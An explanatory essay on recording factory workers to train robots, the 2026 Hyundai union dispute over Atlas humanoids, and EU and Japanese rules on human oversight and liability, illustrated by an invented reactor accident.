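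The research on complacency under reliable automation fits the theory somewhat better, but its participants were also busy with other tasks. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review that includes 14 papers on dividing decisions between people and AI, describes that area as having the strongest theory and the thinnest evidence. It cites a manufacturing study in which workers' sense of influence over AI-assisted decisions was the best predictor of their wellbeing and continued engagement with the tools. Engagement may encourage learning, but it doesn't measure what workers know.

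A factory could test the theory by giving some inspection lines a strong model and others a weaker one, and giving inspectors the final say on half the lines in each group. After six months, it could switch the models off for a shift, recheck every board and count the defects that inspectors missed. The models would have to be off because inspectors who have stopped learning can otherwise score as well as their colleagues by agreeing with a model that is usually right.

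## Factory robots trained on recorded workers, and bargaining over them

Alibaba's packers helped train the company's packing program by ignoring its instructions. Robot developers record workers in much more detail, filming or measuring their hand movements to train robots that could do the same jobs. In 2026 a plan for humanoid robots contributed to strikes at Hyundai Motor in South Korea, and garment workers in India learned that their employers had let outside companies film them to collect training data.

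### Turning a worker's movements into data

The most direct way to record a demonstration is remote operation. A person wears a virtual-reality headset and moves a pair of hand controllers, and the robot's arms follow. The log contains the robot's camera images, its joint angles and the person's commands, so it includes only actions the robot can perform. Boston Dynamics, an American company, trained its humanoid robot Atlas this way in research it published with the Toyota Research Institute in 2025. However, each hour of data requires an hour of both a person's and a robot's time.

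A camera on a worker's head is much cheaper because it needs no robot. Developers call the footage egocentric data. Spandan Roy, a robotics researcher in Hyderabad, told Scroll, an Indian news site, that developers note how objects move, the angles of the hand's joints and any words spoken. But the video does not show how hard the fingers press. A robot's gripper is also a different shape from a hand, so software has to estimate which robot movement would have the same effect. Motion-capture gloves and suits measure the joints directly, but they cost more and can get in the worker's way.

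Objectways, a data company in the south Indian city of Karur, gives its staff claws like a robot's to overcome the difference in shape between human and robot hands. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a man with a camera on his head using the claws to screw lids on and off bottles. The staff repeat the job about 100 times, with bottles of many sizes and materials.

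For heavy parts, a worker can demonstrate the task by pushing the robot itself. *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (Lian, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes a laboratory robot that has to fit a shaft 169.9 mm across into a 170 mm hole. An operator grips the part and guides it in, while the robot senses the push from the current in its motors and moves with it. A camera records the process four times a second. Behaviour cloning turns this record into a starting policy, and reinforcement learning in a simulator refines it. A second network learns from the expert when to turn the part, when to slide it and how large a step to take.

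Someone also has to label the recordings. According to GeekWeek's *Szkolą roboty, które zabiorą im chleb. Nowa rzeczywistość pracowników fizycznych*, a company called Label AI labels each action in hours of video from Indian workplaces and sells the results to robot makers, mostly in the United States. If labellers also mark which attempts succeeded, they decide what counts as good work, perhaps without ever having done the job themselves. The developer then trains a model to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The training resembles the evaporator example, but with images and an instruction as inputs instead of the temperature.

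Training can continue once the robot is at work. Suppose a robot is about to set down a metal bracket upside down, and a person takes over by remote control and turns the bracket over. Engineers can train the model on the logged correction, much as in Ross and colleagues' DAgger method. If a worker on the line turns the bracket by hand instead, the log may show that the robot failed but not how it should have moved. A worker who corrects the robot through its controls is therefore also training it, even if the job description doesn't mention this.

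### A humanoid at BMW

One of the longest factory trials of a humanoid took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Figure 02 robot loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Chea (2026), in *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant*, reports that the robot handled 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months and contributed to 30,000 cars. That is 72 parts an hour. The robot reportedly worked ten-hour weekdays, so 1,250 hours is 125 days of work, or about half the weekdays in the period.

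Chea gives neither a success rate nor a count of human interventions, which would reveal more than the totals. At 72 parts an hour, a robot that places 99 per cent of parts correctly needs help about every 83 minutes. At 99.9 per cent, it needs help about once every 14 hours, so one person could look after many robots.

The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, succeeds in 99 per cent of its missions at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries in Singapore. This is not comparable to a success rate for assembly work, because Spot inspects equipment and does not assemble anything. GlobalFoundries will begin testing Atlas in early 2027.

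### Hyundai's plan for Atlas

Hyundai Motor Group, which owns Boston Dynamics, presented the production version of its Atlas robot in Las Vegas in January 2026. It plans to use the robots at its Georgia plant from 2028, starting with sequencing, or arranging parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, reports that the group wants about 25,000 of the robots across Hyundai and Kia factories and plans to have them assembling parts by 2030.

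Atlas practises at a training centre on the Georgia site, which began full operation in September. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports that the centre has car bodies, shelves and workbenches arranged as in a real factory, and that researchers watch closely as the robot lifts wheels and carries parts. Boston Dynamics says that Atlas needs experience outside the laboratory because its abilities improve with more data. A factory that accepts the robots therefore also supplies data that can improve them.

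Hyundai justifies the robots partly as a way to reduce injuries. According to Just Auto, the company intends Atlas to take on higher-risk work and reduce physical strain. This is a good argument for having a robot lift wheels all day, since that work can wear out a person's back. It applies less well to the robots' first jobs, sorting and moving parts, which The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026) calls relatively low-intensity.

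More than 2,000 Hyundai production workers reach retirement age each year, as 권 and 황 report in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (2026), and robots could fill some of the gaps without layoffs. But Hyundai's production workers earn about 100 million won ($68,000) a year on average, so the company could probably recruit people if it wanted to. The labour shortage in Korea is partly a result of hiring decisions.

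Competition may be Hyundai's best argument for using robots. Chea reports that Tesla is testing its own humanoid, Optimus, in Texas and planning a line to build a million a year, while the Chinese developer UBTech has placed robots with several carmakers. If these robots make rivals' cars cheaper, Hyundai's workers could lose jobs by keeping robots out. Kim Eun-hye, an opposition member of parliament, put the argument more harshly, accusing the union of closing the country to robots. 세계일보's *현대차 노조 "로봇, 합의 없이 1대도 안돼"…국힘 "'로봇 쇄국' 선언" 비판* (2026) reports that her party called the union's stance a 21st-century Luddite movement.

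### The union's demand and the August agreement

In a newsletter on 22 January, the union had warned that "not a single robot using new technology" could come in unless management and the union agreed first (Reuters' translation, carried in ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026). The union wanted a say over the robots' entry and did not rule them out for ever.

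The newsletter also calculated that three workers covering a job around the clock cost 300 million won a year, whereas a robot costs only maintenance after the purchase, Lee reported in *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines* (2026). Chea gives a market estimate of roughly 200 million won for one Atlas. On those figures, leaving out maintenance, the robot would pay for itself in eight months if it could do as much as three people on consecutive shifts, which Hyundai has not shown. The company gave no figures for robot numbers or labour savings at an investor meeting on 26 August, according to 김 (2026) in *'아틀라스' 상용화 청사진 제자리...현대차 "2028년 HMGMA 배치"만 재확인*.

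The union was also worried that production was moving from Korea to Georgia. The move limits the union's power over Atlas, because its leverage comes from being able to stop production in Korea, and it does not bargain for the workers in Georgia. By the time Hyundai wants to use the robots in Korea, they may have had years of practice in a factory where the union has no say.

Hyundai's wage talks opened on 6 May, and partial strikes followed in July. BHRRC's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) describes the July action as the first time a carmaker's plant had stopped over humanoids. But the union also wanted a bonus worth 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit, so it is impossible to say how many strike hours were about robots. On 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor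 wage talks end in tentative deal* gives an industry estimate of 55,200 unbuilt cars and 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. Hyundai's own estimate, in Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026), was more than 1 trillion won.

Hyundai and the union reached a tentative agreement on 25 August, and 61.5 per cent of the members who voted approved it. Both sides accepted that the company needs robotics and AI to compete, and promised to share progress on new technology openly and respond to the changes together. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) adds that they will hold further talks on employment when new businesses start. The reported terms do not include the veto the union had demanded in January.

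Hyundai also agreed to hire 200 production workers in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. 권 and 황 interpret the deal as an exchange in which the company got automation and the union got jobs. But at 2,000 retirements a year, the 500 recruits would replace only an eighth of the about 4,000 people who will leave over two years. Unless Hyundai hires more, its workforce can shrink considerably without dismissals. The union seems to have protected its current members better than potential future hires.

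The union valued the package at 40.84 million won per member for the year, including 15 company shares. The shares give members a small stake in any profit from Atlas, but neither they nor the bonus are payment for training it. None of the union's reported demands concerned recordings of its members' work.

### Filmed at work in India

Workers at a Pearl Global garment factory in Gurugram, near Delhi, had much less to bargain with. Scroll reports that in early April 2026, executives from Egolab, an outside firm that sells head-camera footage to robotics companies, handed out cameras at the factory. The executives said they wanted to find out what people did during their shifts. The workers, who earn 20,000 to 30,000 rupees a month, told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent. Egolab's head of business operations said the firm had obtained it "in our own way" but did not explain further.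 One worker sometimes switched the camera off.

Egolab claims that companies including Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI use such data, but Scroll found no confirmation from the companies. If the claim is true, recordings of an Indian sewing machinist's movements could be used to train the robots that Hyundai's union is bargaining over.

In return for access, Egolab offered factories a report on their workers' efficiency. A sample report listed a best and a worst worker, put idle time at 2.2 hours a day, and broke that time down by activity, including talking to each other. The same footage thus serves both to train robots and to judge the workers who demonstrate the work. Workers who know this may hurry or hide their pauses, which could make the recordings less useful for training.

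Pay for recording varies widely. Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers' heads* summarises a Guardian investigation of six factories, where workers received no separate payment for footage that technology firms bought. None of the seven firms interviewed said it had asked workers directly for consent. Elsewhere, some workers earn 250 to 350 rupees an hour for recording, according to Dar, in *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs*. GeekWeek reports a supplement of about one euro an hour at a car-parts factory.

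Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur six days a week, from about nine to six, for $90 a month, or roughly 38 cents an hour. She had worn a camera three times before NPR's reporter told her what it was for. A recording fee of 300 rupees, or about $3, would be eight times her hourly wage, so being paid for footage would make a large difference to someone in her position.

Workers who know why they are being recorded may still not have a free choice. Geeta Thatra of the Work Fair and Free Foundation asks whether they can realistically refuse without fearing for their jobs. Some have resisted anyway. Truthout's *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* describes how tailors near Delhi, whose managers had told them the cameras would impress clients, opened the devices and played the memory cards on their phones.

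It is also unclear who owns the recordings, but in practice the factory or the data company controls and sells them. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology and society, told Scroll that such footage falls outside India's data protection law because nobody needs to know whose hands it shows. But at Gurugram the executives wrote down each camera's serial number beside a worker's identity number, so at least at first the footage could be linked to individual workers.

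Chinese cities and companies have opened centres where hired operators steer robots through tasks all day to produce recordings. Like the staff at Objectways, these operators know what the recordings are for because making them is the job. Disclosure is therefore not an issue, but knowing the purpose does not give the operators any rights over the recordings.

### What workers can bargain over

Workers can try to negotiate over the recording, the introduction of the robots, the use of recordings to judge workers, and a share of the gain. German law gives works councils, which employees elect separately from their union, power over many of these matters. Korean law relies more on the union's ability to strike.

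| Subject | German works council | Korean union |
|---|---|---|
| Recording workers | The employer needs its agreement | Can bargain and strike |
| Introducing robots | The employer must consult it, and needs its agreement if the robots can monitor workers | Can bargain, and can strike if the plan affects working conditions |
| Judging workers from recordings | The employer needs its agreement | Can bargain and strike |
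| Sharing the gain | Has a say in how bonuses work but not in the total | Can bargain and strike over the amount |

The German council's strongest right comes from section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply it to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A head camera clearly qualifies, and a humanoid robot probably does too if its cameras film identifiable people nearby. A council could therefore insist on rules about the footage before the robot starts work. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

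The council has less power over the decision to automate. The employer must consult it about new equipment, and since 2021 the act has mentioned artificial intelligence and made it easier for the council to bring in an expert. If robots would fundamentally change the plant, the council can usually obtain a social plan with severance pay or retraining, but it cannot prevent the change or call a strike.

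Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics told Chea's newspaper that German unions understand the benefits of humanoids and support them. She may be right, but the BMW and Mercedes-Benz trials that Chea describes offer little evidence of what a German works council would accept, because they took place in South Carolina and Hungary, where the German act does not apply.

In Korea, a union law amendment known as the Yellow Envelope Law took effect on 10 March 2026. It allows lawful labour disputes over management decisions that affect working conditions. Courts had often ruled strikes over such decisions unlawful. A plan to replace assemblers in Korea with robots seems to fit the new wording, but a plan to use robots in Georgia fits less easily because any effect on Korean jobs is indirect.

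The amendment also limits the damages employers can recover from strikers. In the August agreement, Hyundai dropped ten claims and asset freezes against the union, worth 21.17 billion won. The amendment can also oblige a company to bargain with subcontractors' employees if it controls their working conditions. Subcontracted workers may need that right most if a carmaker tries out robots on their jobs first. But the law doesn't require an employer to agree to anything, so a veto over robots would have to be in the contract, and Hyundai's union did not get one.

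### Lasting payment for a demonstration

Supporters of lasting payment point out that a recording can remain useful after the worker has left. A wage pays for an hour of sewing, but if the factory films that hour and sells the film, it has a second product that the worker never agreed to make. In 2023 American film actors won a contract that requires consent and payment for their digital replicas, and a sewing machinist could argue that recordings of hand movements should be treated the same way.

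The usual reply is that wages already buy the know-how. Employers own what people make at work, they often paid for the training, and workers have always taught their replacements without a royalty. Daicel, for example, treats its veterans' methods as the company's intellectual property. This reply is reasonable when a firm uses a recording to run its own plant and the pay reflects the skill involved, but weak when the firm sells the footage to outsiders without telling the worker. Even within a firm, German law makes an exception for patentable inventions, which an employer must pay for on top of the wage if it claims them, but a good way of holding cloth wouldn't qualify.

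A royalty may still be a poor way to pay people whose footage goes into a huge collection. Suppose developers use 100 million hours of video and set aside 5 per cent of $1 billion in yearly sales for the people in it. Someone who recorded 100 hours would get $50 a year. An hourly fee of 300 rupees would pay them about $310 immediately, an amount the royalty would take about six years to match. The royalty would be worth more only if the robots sold very well for a long time, and workers who earn $90 a month can't easily afford that risk.

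Workers are in a stronger position to bargain when a model depends on only a few experts. If three fitters supply all the demonstrations for a difficult assembly job, the company can identify their contribution, and they could reasonably ask for a payment every year the company uses the model. They would also have the bargaining power to get it, at least until they finished recording.

Paying demonstrators would also miss many of the people the robots affect. Kapoor notes that the person in the footage has no direct link to the person it harms. A tailor in Gurugram might help train a robot that replaces somebody in another country who never wore a camera. Kapoor therefore argues for collective rights over the data, which could mean a retraining fund or a union's right to refuse filming on behalf of everyone. It is hard to see who would run such a fund across borders, but a union or works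 council could negotiate one within a single company.

Workers need to settle the payment, whatever its form, before recording starts. Unlike a record-playback tape, a general model can use old demonstrations for new tasks, and a developer can't easily remove one person's movements from a trained model.

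## European and Japanese rules on oversight and liability

An agreement on what to pay for a demonstration does not settle who is responsible when the trained model makes a bad choice. Suppose a chemical company in the European Union runs a reactor at 90 °C. A model trained on five years of experienced workers' choices sets the temperature by controlling the heating system directly. The workers usually added heat when a reaction started slowly, so the model does the same.

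One night the plant starts using raw material from a new source, which reacts slowly at first and then very fast. The model raises the target to 96 °C. A veteran who had seen the delivery note might have waited, but nobody gave the model that information. The operator has eight minutes to intervene between the first odd reading and the opening of the relief valve, but is busy with two other reactors and does not. The overheating ruins a batch worth €200,000, and escaping vapour burns a maintenance worker.

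| Party | Part in the accident | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Did not intervene | Lowering the target or switching to manual |
| Employer | Changed the material and gave one person three reactors | Running the first new batches by hand |
| Integrator | Connected the model to the heating system with a ceiling of 100 °C | A lower ceiling |
| Model supplier | Trained the model on the employer's logs | A warning when conditions look unfamiliar |

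The veteran workers' choices suited the old material. European product law does not treat someone who only demonstrated a task as the maker of the model.

### Whether the AI Act covers the reactor

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its main duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Two of those duties concern human oversight. Article 14 covers the design of the system, and Article 26 covers the "deployer", here the employer.

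The EU AI Act classes some systems as high-risk because of how they are used. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists these uses, which include safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include chemical plants.

A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if it has no safety function. Their example is software that saves energy by making a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. It qualifies if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. By the same reasoning, the reactor's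 model would be a safety component, even though its purpose is to make good batches.

How the model is classified depends on the rest of the plant. If a separate interlock had cut off the heat at 93 °C, the same mistake might have spoiled the batch without hurting anyone, and the model would probably have counted as an optimiser. This is reasonable safety policy, since an interlock is more dependable than a busy operator, but it leaves operators at well-protected plants with the weakest legal claim to oversee the model. The definition mentions damage to property, and a spoiled batch is damaged property, but the draft excludes purely financial loss, so it is unclear whether a spoiled batch alone would change the classification.

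The product condition may exclude even more systems. A reactor vessel under pressure usually needs an outside assessment. But EU pressure equipment law does not cover an industrial installation that its user assembles on site, and a temperature controller may belong to the installation rather than to the vessel. Under the Commission's draft, an add-on or a remote service can be a safety component, but the draft does not define the boundary between the vessel and the plant. An evaporator that boils syrup below atmospheric pressure would be more clearly outside the class.

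It is also uncertain whether a rulebook taken from operators, like those used on the cement kilns, legally counts as AI. The act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, but a new annex of codes for the bodies that assess AI includes expert and knowledge-based systems.

Software that evaluates the operators is easier to classify, because the list of sensitive uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the employer ranked operators by how often they overrode the model, the ranking system could be high-risk even if the model that controlled the temperature was not.

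### New dates and a different route for machinery

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for safety components in regulated products by a year, explaining that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | Law | Effect on the plant |
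|---|---|---|
| After 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | Covers software first sold or put into use after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | An outside body must assess self-evolving safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, listed uses | Covers software that rates operators |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act, regulated products | Articles 14 and 26 cover the model if it is a safety component of, for example, a pressure vessel |

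The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation, but still covers systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May before this change, make much the same distinction.

If the accident happened before August 2028, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to the reactor's model, and they might not apply afterwards either. A high-risk system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, as do new copies of the same type and model. Suppliers therefore have a reason to release a model by July 2028 and keep its design unchanged. The amended text does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Fitting the same network to another winter's log may not count, but adding new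 inputs or removing a temperature limit seems more likely to.

The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the act's duties, including Articles 14 and 26, do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, explains that a manufacturer should not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

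The legal guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That is accurate for the design of the machine, because the Commission must carry over Article 14, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. Other workplace safety law still requires employers to assess risks and train their staff, but the AI Act's explicit requirement to give the overseer authority has no guaranteed equivalent for machinery. An employer's duties for the same model could therefore depend on whether the law treats it as part of a pressure vessel or part of a machine.

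### What the oversight duties would require

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the design duty. The supplier must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends.

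Pressing "stop" must halt the system in a safe state. At the invented reactor, a button that froze the heating at its latest setting would be useless. At Iwakuni, the operator released an interlock, which stopped the stirring and made the reactor more dangerous. A suitable button for such a reactor would turn off the heating and keep the stirring and cooling running.

The European Commission's *Article 26* first requires employers to choose an overseer who has "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. The authority requirement addresses the doubt that led operators at Yokkaichi to phone before stopping the AI. The act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide when and how to intervene.

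The employer must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think normal use presents a risk, and report a serious incident immediately. If the model had overheated a batch the week before without hurting anyone, continuing to use it could have been a breach.

But Article 26 sets no limit on how many reactors one person may watch, and it leaves employers free to organise their own resources. A company that trained the operator, confirmed the operator's right to stop the model and then assigned three reactors could show complete paperwork, but it would be difficult to decide whether it had given the "necessary support".

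The AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It does not require their agreement. In Germany, however, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement to introduce monitoring devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that countries and collective agreements may give workers more protection.

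### Safety functions that change themselves

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for six categories of machinery, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Another is machines with such a system built in, though the assessor has to examine only that system.

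In the invented plant, a learned model that decides when to start emergency cooling on a machine could need an outside assessment, because its purpose is to prevent an accident. A model that only picks a temperature for the best yield would not need one, even though a bad choice might cause the emergency. A manufacturer can avoid the extra assessment by leaving emergency cooling to a conventional interlock, which is probably the better design for most reactors anyway.

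Cristal Standards (2025) points out on its trade blog that the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The phrase ordinarily suggests a model that keeps learning in use, rather than one that engineers train once and then freeze. But Cristal Standards warns that the term may cover much more than technologists assume. Until regulators or courts settle its meaning, a supplier who relies on the narrow reading takes a risk.

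Manufacturers must consider how such a machine may behave after it is sold. Its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, notes that the machine must also store data on the decisions of its safety software. The regulation requires these data to be kept for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance to the authorities, and this rule gives injured workers no right to see them.

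### Paying for the injury and the batch

Accident insurance will probably be the first to compensate an injured maintenance worker. In Germany, for example, statutory insurance pays for treatment and any pension, and the worker generally cannot sue the employer or a colleague unless the person being sued caused the injury deliberately. The worker or the insurer may still have a claim against an outside manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853.

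The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the injured person cannot prove they were careless. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it on a computer or uses it over the internet. The worker could claim against the model supplier and, if the integrator sold a complete control system, against the integrator too. Each would be liable for the whole amount and could seek a contribution from the other. A model sold before the directive's starting date stays under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software.

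A product that makes a harmful choice is defective only if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its foreseeable use and any ability to go on learning. The supplier might argue that nobody can expect a model to handle a material it has never met. The worker could reply that factories change materials all the time, so a safe model would at least have given a warning. The worker's argument seems stronger, unless the supplier had clearly told the employer to switch the model off for new materials.

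The worker still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the worker shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or a description of the training data. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the worker may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

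Workers may have trouble getting the records they need to support a claim. A worker has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but Article 26 only requires the employer to keep a high-risk system's logs for six months. The directive's disclosure rule applies only to the defendant, so if the worker sues the supplier and the employer has the logs, the worker must rely on national law to get them.

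The operator's inaction would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the maintenance worker, because the directive does not allow reductions for a third party's acts or omissions. National rules that shield employers may complicate this. If the vapour had burned the operator instead, the court could have reduced the compensation because the operator was partly at fault, so a supplier would have a strong reason to argue that eight minutes was enough time to act.

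None of this covers the €200,000 batch. Companies cannot claim under the directive, which also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The employer has to rely on its contracts with the supplier and the integrator, which may cap those firms' liability. It might also seek compensation from the operator, although many countries limit what an employee owes for a mistake at work. German courts normally excuse slight negligence and divide the loss between employer and employee for ordinary negligence.

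Retraining the model can change who is liable. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into use becomes its manufacturer. The supplier would probably remain responsible if the employer retrained the model on a fresh log with a tool the supplier provided for that purpose. But the employer could become the manufacturer if it retrained the model for a different reaction without the supplier's approval and this created a new hazard. An employer that built a model from the decisions of its own experienced staff would be the manufacturer from the start, because the directive includes companies that develop products for their own use. Being the manufacturer would matter most if the vapour hurt a neighbour, since accident insurance often protects the employer against claims from its own staff.

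The AI Act has a similar rule for anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. Since the Omnibus, the original supplier must give the new supplier documents, technical access and information about known failures. The original supplier does not have this duty if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

The Commission proposed another directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue someone for careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A claim that the employer should not have put one operator in charge of three reactors therefore still depends on national law.

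### Japan's guidelines for plants

The council of three Japanese ministries that described the Yokkaichi and Kawasaki projects issued guidelines in November 2020 on assessing AI reliability, specifically for industrial plants, and revised them in March 2021.

Under the guidelines, the plant's owner and the AI's developer first decide what the system has to achieve in use, then how reliably it must avoid dangerous errors and how well it must perform. The required level of safety depends on how serious the harm could be and on whether a person or another device can prevent it. The developer then checks the model and its data, including whether the data cover the situations in which the model will be used and how the company will maintain quality in operation.

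At the invented reactor, the check on data would have been the most useful, because it might have prevented the mistake that Article 14 relies on a person to notice and correct. Someone reviewing the veterans' logs would have had to ask which conditions the logs left out, and a change of raw material is an obvious candidate. A good answer could have led to a lower temperature ceiling or a rule that operators run the first batches with the new material by hand.

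The guidelines also apply to ordinary process control that may fall outside the EU's high-risk class. However, they are voluntary, so companies are not fined for ignoring them and operators gain no right to demand an assessment. Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 does not set fines for developers or users either. European duties are enforceable, but they are narrower and will not apply to the reactor until 2028.

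Japan's liability rules also differ from Europe's. The Product Liability Act of 1994 covers manufactured physical goods, so a model supplied over the internet is not a product by itself, though a controller with a faulty model built in can be. Unlike the European directive, the act does not exclude business property, so a Japanese company could try to recover the value of the batch from the maker of a defective controller without proving negligence.

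### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Compensation does not settle who deserves blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody deserves blame for what some learning machines do. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can know and control what it will do. When a machine changes its own rules in operation, its maker loses that control without the operator gaining it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot fill.

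The reactor's model is a weaker example of a responsibility gap than the ones Matthias had in mind, because it stopped learning before it went into use. Its supplier still could not have predicted its exact response to the new material. But the supplier and the employer could have predicted that the model would sometimes choose badly in unfamiliar conditions, and they could have limited the damage. Whether there is a gap depends on whether blame requires foreseeing the particular error or only that errors will happen. For a company that connects a model to a heater, the second seems enough. This question doesn't matter for product liability, because the manufacturer must pay whether or not anyone deserves blame.

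In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argued that the person nearest to an accident can be wrongly blamed for it, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where official accounts stressed operators' errors even though the control room's information about a valve was misleading.

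The operator of the invented reactor is in this position. The log shows eight minutes without an intervention, and it is much easier to read than a neural network or a decision about staffing. Article 26 puts its legal duties on the employer, but it also requires the employer to assign someone to oversee the system, and that person is an obvious suspect after an accident. Blame doesn't have to fall on the operator, though. The committee that investigated Iwakuni looked well beyond the operator's mistake there.

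In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for closing the gap. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

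The reactor fails the first condition because the change of material was a good reason to wait but could not affect the model's choice. It probably also fails the second. The supplier's engineers understood the model but had not heard about the new material, while the employer's buyers knew about the material but not the model. The operator could override the system but did not understand either well enough. If an engineer had known both and set a lower ceiling, the plant might have met the conditions even with nobody watching that night. Meaningful control in this sense can come from people who made their decisions months earlier, so it does not guarantee the person on shift any real authority.

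### Whether people can do the overseeing

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what they require. People follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice and rarely improve the result reliably. The policies can then do harm, because promising oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets its makers and buyers shift responsibility to front-line staff.

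Green proposed that, before using an algorithm, a public agency should have to justify it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public could then review the case. His evidence comes from decisions such as bail and welfare, where the right answer is often disputed. A reactor gives faster and clearer feedback about mistakes, which should help operators learn, but it may also leave them much less time to act.

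Defenders of oversight reply that it often fails because organisations do not give people what they need. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues say that overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the role. Training helps with understanding, and a stop button provides power if the company lets people use it. Time to think and a manageable workload also matter.

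Suppose the operator in the invented accident checks each reactor every ten minutes, and cooling takes five minutes to work. The operator must then notice the problem within three minutes of the first odd reading. If trouble is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, the chance of noticing it in time is three in ten. Training would not raise that chance, but an alarm at the first odd reading would, as long as the operator could respond at once. Assigning fewer reactors to each operator would also raise it if it let them check each one more often.

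The experiments described earlier support both sides, since heatmaps helped Siemens inspectors, but not radiologists, catch a model's mistakes. Green is therefore right to ask for evidence from the job itself, and factories are better placed than most government agencies to provide it.

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but sets no pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may prove little, and realistic tests, which cost more and have to suit the workplace. A checklist at the reactor would confirm that the operator had attended a course and that the stop button worked. A realistic test would simulate an unannounced change in the raw material during an ordinary shift, while each operator also had two other reactors to watch, and count how many operators acted within three minutes.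 If few did, the company would do better to lower the temperature ceiling than to repeat the course.
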